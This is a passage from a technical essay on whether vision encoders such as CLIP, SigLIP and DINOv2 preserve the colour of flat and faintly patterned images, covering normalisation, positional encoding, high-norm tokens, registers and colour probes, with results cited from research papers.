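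CLIP's image encoders don't use instance normalisation. Some are ResNets rather than Vision Transformers, and these use batch normalisation. Once the model is trained, batch normalisation uses averages stored during training, so it acts like another set of fixed constants. The first convolution in the ResNet encoders also pads the normalised image with zeros, which is equivalent to adding a thin frame of warm grey. A flat red image is therefore no longer uniform after the first layer.

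### Why layer normalisation keeps the colour

Vision transformers use layer normalisation throughout, and its name invites the same suspicion. The formula looks the same, but the averages run in a different direction. As Kumar, Dehghani and Houlsby (2023), in *Dual PatchNorm*, describe it, layer normalisation takes each token separately and computes μ and σ over that token's own entries:

LN(t) = γ(t − μ) / σ + β

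In a flat image all the patches are alike, but the entries within one token differ because each comes from a different filter. The other patches don't affect μ or σ, so it doesn't matter that they have the same colour. The colour would vanish as it does under instance normalisation only if all 1,024 entries of e + p_i were equal.

Layer normalisation removes a token's overall scale and any constant added to all its entries. Two flat colours would therefore become indistinguishable at a patch if one colour's token were a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. This is very unlikely, because both tokens include the same fixed p_i and the relation would have to hold across all 1,024 entries.

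The exception is an encoder with no bias or position at the input. Its token is e alone, and halving z halves e, which layer normalisation undoes. With CLIP's constants, pure red and (189, 58, 52), the colour halfway between red and the warm grey, would come out practically the same. The usual design doesn't lose the difference, because the normalised copy goes into attention while the original token is kept, as Yang and colleagues' equations show. CLIP's first layer normalisation does replace the token itself, but only after CLIP has added the position.

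Kumar and colleagues' own proposal, Dual PatchNorm, is more damaging to flat colours. It applies layer normalisation to the raw pixels of each patch and again after the patch embedding. The pixels of a flat patch have only three values, one per channel, so the first normalisation has the same effect as TensorFlow's function, one patch at a time. If the constants are the same in every channel, white, black and grey patches all produce the same token.

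Kumar and colleagues didn't test flat images, but on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs for classification, their method raised accuracy by between 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points for five sizes of Vision Transformer. An encoder can therefore lose the difference between a plain white patch and a plain black one and still score higher on an ordinary benchmark, presumably because photographs contain enough texture and colour to make up for it. So good benchmark scores don't show that an encoder can handle flat images.

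They also tried RMSNorm, which divides by the typical size of the values without subtracting their mean. With SigLIP's constants, this would turn every flat grey lighter than the middle, up to white, into +1 and every darker one, down to black, into −1, before any learned scaling. Shades on the same side of the middle would therefore become identical. With RMSNorm, accuracy fell for three of the five sizes.

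### Faint patterns

Near-flat images need one more term. Suppose that a pattern q, with values between −1 and 1, lies on top of the flat colour with amplitude a, so that each pixel has the value x + aq. Normalisation with fixed constants and the patch embedding are both linear apart from constant offsets, so the pattern simply adds to the token:

t_i = e + a f_i + p_i

The vector f_i is the filters' output for the part of q in patch i, after each channel of q is divided by its d. It doesn't depend on a.

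For a white page with letters at level 250 instead of 255, q is −1 in the letters and 0 elsewhere, and a is 5/255, or about 0.02. For the same letters in black, a is 1. The faint letters therefore change each token in the same direction as black ones, but only 1/51 as much. This stage has no threshold below which a pattern disappears, so the change reaches the first layer, but how well an encoder responds to such a small change has to be measured.

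Normalising with the image's own mean and standard deviation instead amplifies faint patterns. For a pattern on a grey background, the standard deviation is proportional to the pattern's amplitude a, so dividing by it cancels a. An image with half its pixels at 250 and half at 255 becomes a pattern of −1 and +1, exactly as if it were half black and half white. A perfectly blank page would become all zeros, but the faint variations in a scan of that page could become strong noise.

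Some patterns vanish completely, even when normalisation uses fixed constants. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers may erase a pattern whose amplitude is less than half a level. Shrinking a black and white checkerboard of single pixels to half its size averages it to a flat grey before the encoder receives it.

Large patches also make the embedding lose some patterns completely. CLIP's ViT-B/32 model maps each patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, linearly to a token of 768 entries, so at least 2,304 independent patterns map to zero. For each of these, f_i is zero, and a patch with the pattern yields the same token as a flat one, however strong the contrast. Most of them are probably fine textures, which matter little for matching pictures with captions. ViT-L/14 has 588 values per patch and 1,024 entries per token, so its linear map can keep every pattern.

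Normalisation in CLIP and SigLIP preserves the colour information in a flat image as long as the software applies the published settings correctly. One plausible mistake is to rescale twice. Under SigLIP's settings, the software divides pixel values by 255. If a developer's program has already done so, every value ends up between 0 and 0.004. White then normalises to about (−0.99, −0.99, −0.99), red to (−0.99, −1, −1) and black to (−1, −1, −1), so the encoder receives an almost black image whatever colour the developer sent.

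## What the transformer layers do with identical patches

The transformer layers mix information between patches, but every patch of a flat image has the same embedding e, so no patch has information that the others lack.

### Averages of identical vectors

In each attention step, the encoder uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from every token. The output for token i is a weighted average of all the values:

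o_i = a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + … + a_iN v_N

The weight a_ij grows with the dot product of query i and key j, and a function called softmax makes the weights positive and their sum 1. Without a positional encoding, every patch of a flat image would have the same value v, and so

o_i = (a_i1 + a_i2 + … + a_iN) v = v

whatever the weights were. Layer normalisation and the small network treat each token separately, so they can't make identical tokens differ either. This holds at every layer, so the encoder would turn 256 identical patches into 256 copies of one vector.

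An extra token, such as the summary token, changes the vector that identical patches share but doesn't by itself make the patches differ. They all have the same query, so they all give the extra token the same weight and receive the same contribution from it.

### Added, rotary and distance-based positions

CLIP adds a learned vector p_j to the embedding of patch j. So does DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without captions. If V is the matrix that produces the values, and layer normalisation is left out for simplicity, attention gives

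o_i = V e + V (a_i1 p_1 + a_i2 p_2 + … + a_iN p_N)

Attention preserves the colour term in full because its weights sum to 1 and the term is the same in every patch. In a photograph, attention may average a red patch with green ones, but in a flat red image it averages red with red. If an encoder loses the colour of a flat image in these layers, the loss must come from its learned matrices and small networks, not from the averaging.

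Averaging across patches loses more information in a near-flat image than in a perfectly flat one. If one of 256 patches has a faint mark, an even average contains only 1/256 of the mark's strength, although the marked patch keeps its own copy.

Colour can also affect which positions receive attention. The query and the key both contain the patch embedding e and a position embedding, so their dot product includes a term that combines e with p_j. A red image and a blue one can therefore direct attention to different positions, even though the patches within each image are identical.

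Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, without adding anything to the token itself. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the offset between their tokens. The values are not rotated, and in a flat image they are all equal, so their average is still v and the patches remain identical. The patches become different only if there is also an extra token. The angle between its key and a patch's query varies with the patch's position, so the patches give the extra token different weights and take different amounts of its value.

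ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases) subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. It also leaves the values unchanged, so position has no effect on a flat image unless there is an extra token. A corner patch is further from most other patches than a central patch is, so it would usually give the extra token more weight.

Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) removed even that difference in *What DINO Saw*. They work with microscope images of materials, where a patch's position should not matter, and retrained DINOv2 with its learned positions set to zero and ALiBi in every attention layer. They measured distance as if the image's opposite edges were joined, which gives every patch the same set of distances to the others. The patches of a flat image should then stay exactly identical, as long as the extra tokens have the same penalty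 for every patch.

In a test of what each position encoding can express, a single attention layer was trained to output the coordinates of each cell in a 32 by 32 grid of fixed random input. The layer succeeded with learned, sinusoidal and rotary encodings, but failed with ALiBi and with no encoding. The rotary result doesn't carry over to a flat input, because the layer would be averaging equal values and would give the same output for every cell.

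### DINOv2's output for zeros

Yang and colleagues came close to testing a flat image when they fed DINOv2 the array of zeros mentioned earlier. The output varied across the image, with patterns much like the grid-like artefacts the model produces for a photograph of a cat.

Two other observations suggest that the artefacts come from the positional encoding. A version of DINOv2 trained without it produced none, and in a video the artefacts stayed at roughly the same places in the frame while the content changed. In models from small to large, they were broad and smooth in the early layers and finer in the later ones.

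Yang and colleagues therefore split the encoder's output into three parts:

ViT(x) ≈ f(x) + g(E_pos) + h(x, E_pos)

Here f depends only on the content of image x, g depends only on position, and h is a remainder that depends on both. To estimate these terms, the researchers took 768 random crops of each image. The content moves within the frame from crop to crop, while the positional artefact stays in place.

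This procedure can't fully split the output for a flat image, because every crop is the same picture. The content part, f, is one constant vector, and g can't be separated from h. A second colour would help, since subtracting the output for a red image from the output for a blue one removes g and leaves the differences in f and h. The experiment's only flat input was all zeros, so it gives little evidence of how strongly a real colour such as red would show in the output.

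The pictures of these outputs can also mislead. They come from principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average of the vectors and then finds the directions in which they vary most. In a flat image, that average contains the shared colour, so a picture can show a striking pattern even if the differences between patches are tiny compared with what the patches have in common.

The effect appears to be much weaker in CLIP than in DINOv2. Yang and colleagues measured how closely output features follow a patch's coordinates, using the maximal information coefficient, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. On 100 ordinary photographs, DINOv2 scored 0.44 and CLIP scored 0.11. This CLIP model was trained on LAION's data and then tuned to classify photographs, so it isn't the one OpenAI released.

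### How much position CLIP keeps

Pawlowsky and colleagues used a linear probe to measure position information in more encoders. For each image, they fitted a linear model that predicts a patch's horizontal and vertical coordinates from its output token, using about 2.5 per cent of the patches, and tested it on others. The score is R², where 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average position, and a negative value means worse than that.

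They used 100 microscope images, 100 photographs of textures and 100 images of white noise:

| Encoder | Position | Supervised | Microscope images | Textures | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, small | Learned | No | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| DINO, base | Learned | No | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2, small | Learned | No | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2, base | Learned | No | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
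| DINOv3, small+ | Rotary | No | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Masked autoencoder, base | Learned | No | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| SAM | Learned | Yes | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ViT trained on ImageNet, base | Learned | Yes | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| DeiT, base | Learned | Yes | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, base | Learned | Yes | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| EVA02, base | Rotary | Yes | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| DINOv2, small, with ALiBi | Distance | No | −0.06 | 0.26 | −0.91 |
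| DINOv3, small+, with ALiBi | Distance | No | −0.31 | 0.17 | −0.94 |

"Supervised" here means trained with labels, captions or similar guidance. White noise isn't flat, but it comes closest to a flat image because it has no objects or gradients. DINOv2 still scores 0.89 on white noise, while CLIP scores about zero. The kind of training seems to matter more than the kind of position encoding, since the encoders with rotary position encoding have both the highest score in the table and some of the lowest. SAM, which is trained to outline objects, is the exception among the supervised models, perhaps because it started from a masked autoencoder.

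CLIP may still encode position despite its low score. The microscope images were 600 to 800 pixels wide, so with 16-pixel patches the probe would have had only about 35 to 60 patches to learn from, while each token in CLIP's base model has 768 entries. With so few examples, a probe can detect only strong signals.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on far more data to predict a patch's exact position. For ordinary patches in OpenCLIP's base model, the probe was right 6.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing among 196 positions. So CLIP-type encoders keep some information about position, but it is a minor part of their output. The patch tokens of a flat image should therefore be more alike in CLIP than in DINOv2, although neither group measured this on flat images.

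When Pawlowsky and colleagues fed zeros to the ALiBi version of DINOv2, the map of its output showed distinct bars, although this version should have been the clearest case of identical output. They suspected that tiny numerical errors had built up from layer to layer, and tested this by adding random noise to the distances in each layer. The bars faded as they added more noise. In the original DINOv2, adding noise to the learned positions had less effect on the pattern.

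Numerical error is a plausible explanation for the bars, because with exact arithmetic there would probably be nothing to tell the patches apart. Principal component analysis would then magnify the small differences it caused. The bars are a reason to be cautious about maps made this way, but they don't show that the model confused one colour with another.

### High-norm tokens and registers

Large encoders also process a few patches in featureless regions very differently from the rest. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2.4 per cent of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had a norm (the length of the vector) above 150, while most were below 100. These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training.

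High-norm tokens tended to appear on patches that were very similar to their neighbours just after the patch embedding, such as plain background. In a flat image, every patch is identical to its neighbours at that stage. Without a positional signal, either all the patches would become high-norm tokens or none would, so which ones do must depend on position.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the large norms to a few neurons. In OpenCLIP's base model, the norms jump in the small network of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active on the affected patches. The researchers could move the high-norm tokens anywhere in the image, and even arrange them in a heart shape, by changing where such neurons fire.

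The summary token attends heavily to these patches, which makes them attention sinks. A common explanation is that attention weights must sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when the other tokens hold nothing useful to the layer. Putting it on a redundant background patch does little harm.

The tokens at those patches hold less local detail. Darcet and colleagues trained a linear probe to reconstruct a patch's pixels from its token, and the error was 25.2 for high-norm tokens and 18.4 for the rest. Jiang and colleagues used this loss of detail to hide misleading words written on objects. The words made CLIP name the wrong object in 50.5 per cent of cases. When the researchers moved high-norm tokens onto the text, the rate fell to 7.5 per cent, about the same as when they painted over the text with its average colour.

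A high-norm token may therefore lose the colour of its own patch. At DINOv2's usual rate, this would affect only about six of 256 patches, and in a flat image the other 250 contain the same colour. The loss would matter only if a flat image produced far more high-norm tokens than a photograph does, or if later stages relied heavily on the few high-norm tokens.

Registers give the encoder another place for this activity. A register is an extra token with a learned starting value, which the encoder processes along with the patches and discards at the end. Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with registers, and the unusually long patch tokens disappeared from all three. One register was enough to clean up DINOv2's attention maps, but they used four in their main experiments. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent.

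Jiang and colleagues got a similar effect without retraining, by appending a token of zeros and redirecting the neurons' activity to it. OpenCLIP's accuracy at matching photographs to class names stayed at 71.3 per cent. When they silenced the neurons instead, accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. The encoder therefore needs the large norms, but they don't have to be on a patch.

High-norm tokens are distinct from the positional patterns that appear when the input is all zeros. Yang and colleagues found such patterns in smaller models without extreme norms, and weaker ones in DINOv2 even with registers. Model size alone doesn't determine whether high-norm tokens appear. Darcet and colleagues saw them only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in OpenCLIP's base model, where they were at least as common as in a much larger version.

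### Global information, constants or texture

Researchers disagree about what high-norm tokens contain. Darcet and colleagues argue that these tokens hold information about the whole image. They trained a linear classifier on a single token from each image. On ImageNet, accuracy was 69.0 per cent with high-norm tokens and 65.8 per cent with ordinary ones. The gap was far wider for identifying car models, with 85.2 per cent for high-norm tokens and 10.8 per cent for ordinary ones, presumably because a random patch contains little information about which car it belongs to.

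The 2026 reproduction supports this for plain Vision Transformers:

| Encoder | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token | Summary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 50.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 59.2% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| DeiT3, medium | 69.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| DINOv2, small | 55.6% | 57.0% | 74.8% |

These are ImageNet accuracies from Baxevanakis and colleagues, who counted the 2 per cent of each model's tokens with the largest norms as high-norm. In the small DINOv2 model, which has no real outliers, the two kinds of patch token score almost the same. The pattern doesn't hold for every architecture. In PVT, which reduces its resolution in stages, ordinary tokens scored 69.3 per cent and high-norm tokens 63.5 per cent.

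Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, reach the opposite conclusion for the CLIP encoder in LLaVA. They averaged the high-norm tokens of each image and compared the averages across 1,000 random images. The cosine similarity was always above 0.99. They conclude that these tokens are largely the same whatever the image and work as placeholders.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose every high-norm token is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and an image-specific vector of length 1, with all these vectors at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between tokens from two images is then 100/101, or 0.99. A linear classifier can ignore the shared vector and use the rest, so it can still identify the object in a photograph from nearly constant tokens. It might also be able to identify the colour of a flat image, though neither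 group tested this.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) offer a third view in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a token down into a few active features, and had a vision-language model describe the image patches that activated each feature most. Features from high-norm tokens mostly concerned background and texture, which they call a "texture sink". Removing the five most active features from the registers lowered the similarity of the model's output to the original by 48.17 per cent, compared with only 0.31 per cent for the high-norm tokens.

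This is the weakest evidence of the three because it comes from layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model, which Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues both found has no high-norm outliers. Varma and colleagues still selected the 2.37 per cent of its tokens with the highest norms, and these may be ordinary tokens at the upper end of the range. The register result is also hard to interpret, since removing the five least active features did almost as much damage (47.05 per cent).

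In CLIP-type encoders, high-norm tokens most likely consist of a large constant part and a small part that summarises the image. The texture account would need to be tested on a model that clearly has high-norm tokens.

### Answers without the sinks

LLaVA seems to answer equally well without these tokens. Fan and colleagues removed sinks from the input of LLaVA-1.5's language model and compared average benchmark scores. They treated CLIP's high-norm tokens separately from the image tokens that become attention sinks inside the language model. The two groups consist mostly of different tokens.

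| Image tokens removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.7 |
| Sinks of the language model | 52.7 |
| CLIP's high-norm tokens | 52.8 |
| Both | 52.8 |

With both removed, the score on the hallucination benchmarks rose from 61.1 to 61.3. Attention moved from the language model's image sinks to text tokens in the system prompt.

Jiang and colleagues got the same result with a different method. In a LLaVA model built on Llama 3, they moved the high norms into an added register and didn't pass that register to the language model. The average over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and no single benchmark changed by more than 0.8 points. Fan and colleagues report that the language model largely ignores CLIP's high-norm tokens, but Jiang and colleagues saw them distort its attention to the image. The two groups studied different language models, which may explain the disagreement.

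None of this proves that high-norm tokens or attention sinks cause misreports of flat images. If anything, the removal experiments are evidence against it, since tokens that can be removed with little effect are unlikely to determine many answers. But the benchmarks consist of ordinary pictures, in which many other tokens describe the content. Fan and colleagues class about 40 per cent of LLaVA's image tokens as sinks or "dead" tokens. Both kinds are nearly the same for every image, but dead tokens attract little attention. If that share were close to 100 per cent for a flat red square, hardly any tokens would be left to convey its colour to the language model.

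## How colour and low contrast survive in the encoder's output

An encoder such as CLIP produces a summary token and patch tokens, and colour could survive in one kind of output but not the other. CLIP matches captions with an image embedding derived from the summary token, while LLaVA's language model receives the patch tokens. Most experiments on colour in these outputs use pictures with at least two colours, so they give only indirect evidence about flat images.

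### White, grey and black in CLIP

In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) generated 440,000 pictures, each with one plain shape on a plain background. They combined eight shapes, eleven background colours and ten shape colours, and made 500 versions of each combination with different sizes, positions and rotations. The shape always differed in colour from the background, so no picture was a single flat colour.

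They compared each picture's embedding with the text embeddings of the colour words and took the word with the highest cosine similarity as CLIP's answer. The results depended heavily on whether the colours were chromatic, like red or pink, or achromatic, meaning white, grey or black:

| Background | Shape | Answer matched the background | Answer matched the shape | Answer matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
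| Achromatic | Achromatic | 63.80% | 35.96% | 0.24% |
| Achromatic | Chromatic | 6.28% | 91.08% | 2.64% |
| Chromatic | Achromatic | 99.74% | 0.19% | 0.07% |
| Chromatic | Chromatic | 78.62% | 20.42% | 0.96% |

CLIP seldom chose white, grey or black when the picture also contained a chromatic colour. Mentioning the shape or the background in the text hardly helped. When the text was "The color of the object is" followed by a colour word, CLIP chose the correct colour for an achromatic shape on a chromatic background only 0.15 per cent of the time. With the equivalent text about the background, it chose the correct colour for an achromatic background behind a chromatic shape 5.46 per cent of the time.

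The last column matters more for flat images. CLIP rarely matched a picture with a colour that was absent from it, and it readily matched pictures with "white", "grey" and "black" when no chromatic colour was competing. A flat white image contains no chromatic colour, so the bias towards chromatic colours shouldn't by itself produce a wrong answer. But the test offered only colour words, so it can't show whether CLIP would match a white square better with "an empty page" or "a missing picture" than with "white".

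Arias and colleagues also examined individual neurons and found many in the early layers that respond to achromatic colours (white, grey and black), so the bias seems to arise later. The encoder they describe is a ResNet-like convolutional network, so the percentages may differ for the Vision Transformers in most vision-language models.

Printed words override colour even more strongly. When Arias and colleagues showed CLIP colour names printed in a different colour on a white background, it gave the written word for 81.11 per cent of the pictures and the ink colour for 16.72 per cent. On coloured backgrounds, it gave the written word for 59.53 per cent, the background colour for 38.03 per cent and the ink colour for 2.35 per cent. A coloured card with one legible word on it is therefore much harder for CLIP than a plain card.

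Samin, Ahmed and Rafee (2025) tested models on *ColorFoil*, a benchmark that pairs true colour words with false ones. They report that CLIP and its variants also struggled to tell apart colours that look clearly different to people. ViLT, which feeds words and patches into the same transformer, did much better, as did BridgeTower.

LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder but doesn't seem to share the bias against white, grey and black. Nuseir and Ebner, in *Color Perception in Vision-Language Models*, tested twelve models on 1,944 pictures of one shape on a plain background, with nine colours in all. LLaVA-1.5 had F1 scores of 0.87 for white, 0.90 for grey and 0.93 for black. It scored zero for cyan and magenta, because it called magenta "pink" or "red" and usually called cyan "blue".

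Calling magenta "pink" is arguably a difference in vocabulary, so these zeros don't show that the encoder lost the colours. The scores for chromatic colours also cover questions about complementary colours, which test knowledge as well as perception. Newer models did better on cyan and magenta. Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.76 for cyan and 0.69 for magenta, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.91 for each.

### A cosine of 0.98 between separable vectors

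A large shared component can hide a usable difference between two flat images, as it can between high-norm tokens. Suppose that u and v are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and that an encoder produces these outputs:

red = 10u + v

blue = 10u − v

Suppose an encoder maps a red image to 10u + v and a blue image to 10u − v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The two outputs have a dot product of 100 − 1 = 99 and each has length √101, so their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. A linear probe can still separate them perfectly by taking the dot product with v, which gives +1 for red and −1 for blue. If the shared part, 10u, had length 100 instead of 10, the cosine similarity would rise to 0.9998, but the probe would still give +1 and −1.

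The embeddings of two flat images probably share a large component, because the images have the same positional signals, contain no objects, and differ only in colour. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) argues that embeddings generally mix components relevant to a task with irrelevant ones, so the challenge is to find the relevant directions rather than to correct the distances between images. The paper also concludes that the distribution of cosine similarities does not reliably indicate a fault in the embeddings.

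In photographs, a probe also has to handle everything else that varies along v. Flat images of a fixed size don't have this problem, because every pure red one is the same picture and gives the same output. A probe could in principle separate red from blue if their outputs differed by more than the numerical error. It would work on shades it wasn't trained on only if the output also changed in an orderly way from one shade to the next.

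CLIP's own colour naming is a linear classifier too, but one whose weights come from the text encoder. If x is the image embedding and the text embeddings t have equal length, CLIP prefers "red" to "white" when

x · (t_red − t_white) > 0

The image embeddings of red and white may differ most along a direction other than t_red − t_white, so CLIP can choose the wrong word even when a trained probe would find the right colour. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) argues that poor image-text matching doesn't necessarily mean information has been lost, because the language model in a system like LLaVA can also use non-linear features.

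### The dispute over CLIP-blind pairs

*Eyes Wide Shut* (2024) made the opposite view influential, that high similarity is a sign that CLIP encodes different images ambiguously. The paper collected "CLIP-blind pairs", images that CLIP encodes similarly but DINOv2 encodes differently. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, according to CREATIS Myriad's reading-group summary, also titled *Eyes Wide Shut* (2024). The paper used these pairs to build a benchmark called MMVP, in which a model scores on a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. All the models tested, including GPT-4V, struggled with simple questions about visual details.

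*On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings* argued in response that similar embeddings are not always the main cause of a model's errors. Its central example uses pairs of photographs that differ in whether one object is to the left or right of another. The average cosine similarity between the two photographs' embeddings was above 0.99. CLIP did no better than chance at choosing the right caption, but LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same encoder, was nearly always right.

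A later version of the paper has more detailed results. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, also retrained LLaVA with LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to a model. They did this once with the usual patch tokens and once with only the summary token:

| Model | Single images correct | Both images of a pair correct |
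|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with LoRA | 84.5% | 68.9% |
| The same, with only the summary token | 44.2% | 8.7% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% |

CLIP scored 1.9 per cent on pairs, far below chance, because it nearly always preferred the same caption for both images and so got only one of them right. We would expect this from a model whose choice depends on the captions and hardly at all on the difference between the images.

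Because LLaVA-1.5's encoder was frozen, the difference between left and right must have been in CLIP's output, and the results with the summary token suggest that it was mostly in the patch tokens. The cosine of 0.99 describes the image embedding, which LLaVA doesn't use. The reply therefore shows that the encoder as a whole kept the information, but not that the image embedding did.

The original claim isn't wholly refuted either. On MMVP, LLaVA-1.5 got both answers right for 36.0 per cent of the pairs, compared with 14.0 per cent for CLIP and 25 per cent for random guessing. LLaVA's low score could mean that the encoder had lost some of the details. But LLaMA-3-V, which has the same frozen encoder and a different language model, reached 50.0 per cent, so the encoder's output contained at least some of the details LLaVA missed. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the dispute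 is now useful mainly for what it establishes about CLIP's encoder.

Neither side tested flat images, but a flat colour should be easier to preserve than the left-right arrangement of two objects. A summary that averages over the picture can lose that arrangement, but it keeps a colour that every patch shares.

### The eye examination

Nam and colleagues passed 32,768 colours (32 levels in each of three channels) through the CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, apparently each as a flat image. They then computed the cosine similarity between each colour's patch features, excluding the summary token, and those of pure red, pure green and pure blue.

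Similarity to green closely followed a colour's green value, while similarity to red and blue tended to fall as the green value rose. Nam and colleagues think this is why the complete models are less sensitive to differences from green than to differences from red or blue.

They measured that sensitivity by asking LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP whether two coloured samples were the same. One sample was pure red, green or blue, and the other took each of 50,000 colours from a colour wheel. The probability of a "yes" stayed high over a larger area of the wheel for green than for red or blue, whereas people are particularly sensitive to green.

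The link to the encoder is plausible but weaker than it looks. Nam and colleagues rescaled the similarities before comparing them, so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Cosines between 0.98 and 1 would look the same as cosines between 0.2 and 1. Green also contributes about 72 per cent of a screen's luminance, so the pattern may partly reflect how light a colour is. The colours could still be easy to separate even if the unscaled cosines were all very high, as the example with red and blue vectors shows.

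Their fine-tuning results are better evidence that the colour gets through. Before the examination, Nam and colleagues trained each model with LoRA to answer the two types of question they planned to use. One asks whether two boxes have the same colour. The other shows two samples of two boxes each and asks which sample has matching colours, with "no answer" as a third option:

| Model | Same colour, before | Same colour, after | Matching sample, before | Matching sample, after |
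|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 88.38% | 89.79% | 41.20% | 98.59% |
| LLaVA-13B | 96.48% | 95.42% | 32.39% | 99.65% |
| InstructBLIP-3B | 89.79% | 100.0% | 47.53% | 72.53% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 50.00% | 100.0% | 50.00% | 100.0% |
| Random guessing | 50.00% | 50.00% | 33.33% | 33.33% |

The test used colours that were not in the training set. The percentages are consistent with 284 questions of each type, so LLaVA-7B went from 117 right answers to 280 on the matching task.

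If the encoder stayed frozen, its output must already have contained the colours, and the rest of the system learned to use them. Nam and colleagues mention "the same fixed visual encoder" in their abstract, but they use the phrase to explain why models of different sizes can be compared. They report the learning rate and batch size but don't say which parts of the model LoRA changed. The encoder was probably frozen, as it was in LLaVA-1.5's original training, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

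The uncertainty matters less because LLaVA-7B could already compare the colours of two boxes. Before any fine-tuning, it answered the simpler question correctly 88.38 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning probably mostly taught it to handle a more complicated question. The training also involved only about 41 updates (two passes through 2,648 examples in batches of 128), which would be very few for teaching an encoder to distinguish colours from scratch.

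None of this shows how finely the encoder distinguishes shades. The fine-tuned models could match boxes almost perfectly and still accept a wide range of shades as green, because telling different colours apart is easier than noticing a slight shift in shade. ColorBench's questions about exact colour codes require noticing such shifts.

### Colour probes on photographs

Linear probes avoid the problems of cosine similarity, but on photographs they can pick up an object's usual colour as well as the colour actually shown. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained probes for colour on frozen encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and tested them on kinds of object absent from the training set. The probes performed worse without visible colour, so they did use it. But they could still recover an object's usual colour, such as the yellow of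 a banana, from greyscale and falsely coloured pictures.

A probe that succeeds on photographs may therefore rely partly on recognising objects with a typical colour, such as bananas. A flat image would give it only the colour, so its accuracy could be higher or lower. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) tested eleven encoders on standard colour samples and used probes on photographs. Because the encoders differ in training data, size and patch size, it doesn't attribute differences in their colour representations to the training objective alone.

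*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) found colour in CLIP's weights without relying on photographs. It splits each attention head's weight matrix into its main directions and matches these with words. In one head of layer 11 of CLIP's ViT-B/32 model, the directions correspond to colours, including browns, greens and oranges. The paper appears to count layers from zero, which would make layer 11 the last of the model's twelve layers.

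### Faint patterns on a plain field

Near-flat images can be used to test how strong a pattern must be before the encoder's output differs from its output for a flat image. Vision scientists run a similar test on observers, using stripes or noise on a uniform field of luminance L. The luminance of a striped pattern of contrast c varies between L(1 − c) and L(1 + c). The smallest contrast that an observer detects is the threshold, and contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. An observer with a threshold of 0.02 has a sensitivity of 50.

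For comparison, letters at level 250 on a white page at 255 have a contrast of about 0.022 on this scale, so a model would need a sensitivity of roughly 44 to detect them.

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, applied such tests to 45 image encoders. In most of the tests, each encoder processed a uniform grey image and the same image with a faint pattern, usually a small patch of stripes that fades at the edges. Contrasts for the grey patterns ran from 0.001 to 1. The researchers joined the output features into one long vector for each image and measured the difference as

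S = arccos(cosine similarity) / π

which is 0 when the two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

No encoder followed the human sensitivity curve. The encoders tended to be less sensitive to low contrast than people are, and some gave S = 0 at most points near the human threshold. DINOv2 came closest to human vision overall. OpenCLIP responded very inconsistently as the stripes became finer or coarser, and showed no consistent trend as the striped area grew. Its sensitivity also fell faster than people's as the background became darker, so it may find faint marks on a nearly black image especially hard to detect.

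OpenCLIP and DINOv2 matched human data much better when the faint pattern lay over another pattern. Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because the natural images used in training contain many overlapping patterns but few barely visible ones on uniform backgrounds. If so, training prepares an encoder less well for near-flat images than for most others.

Cai and colleagues had to modify the encoders to accept fractional pixel values, because ordinary image files can't store the weakest patterns. Their usual background is a grey at about level 137 out of 255. One level up or down changes its luminance by about 1.6 per cent, so rounding to whole levels erases any pattern with a contrast below about 0.008.

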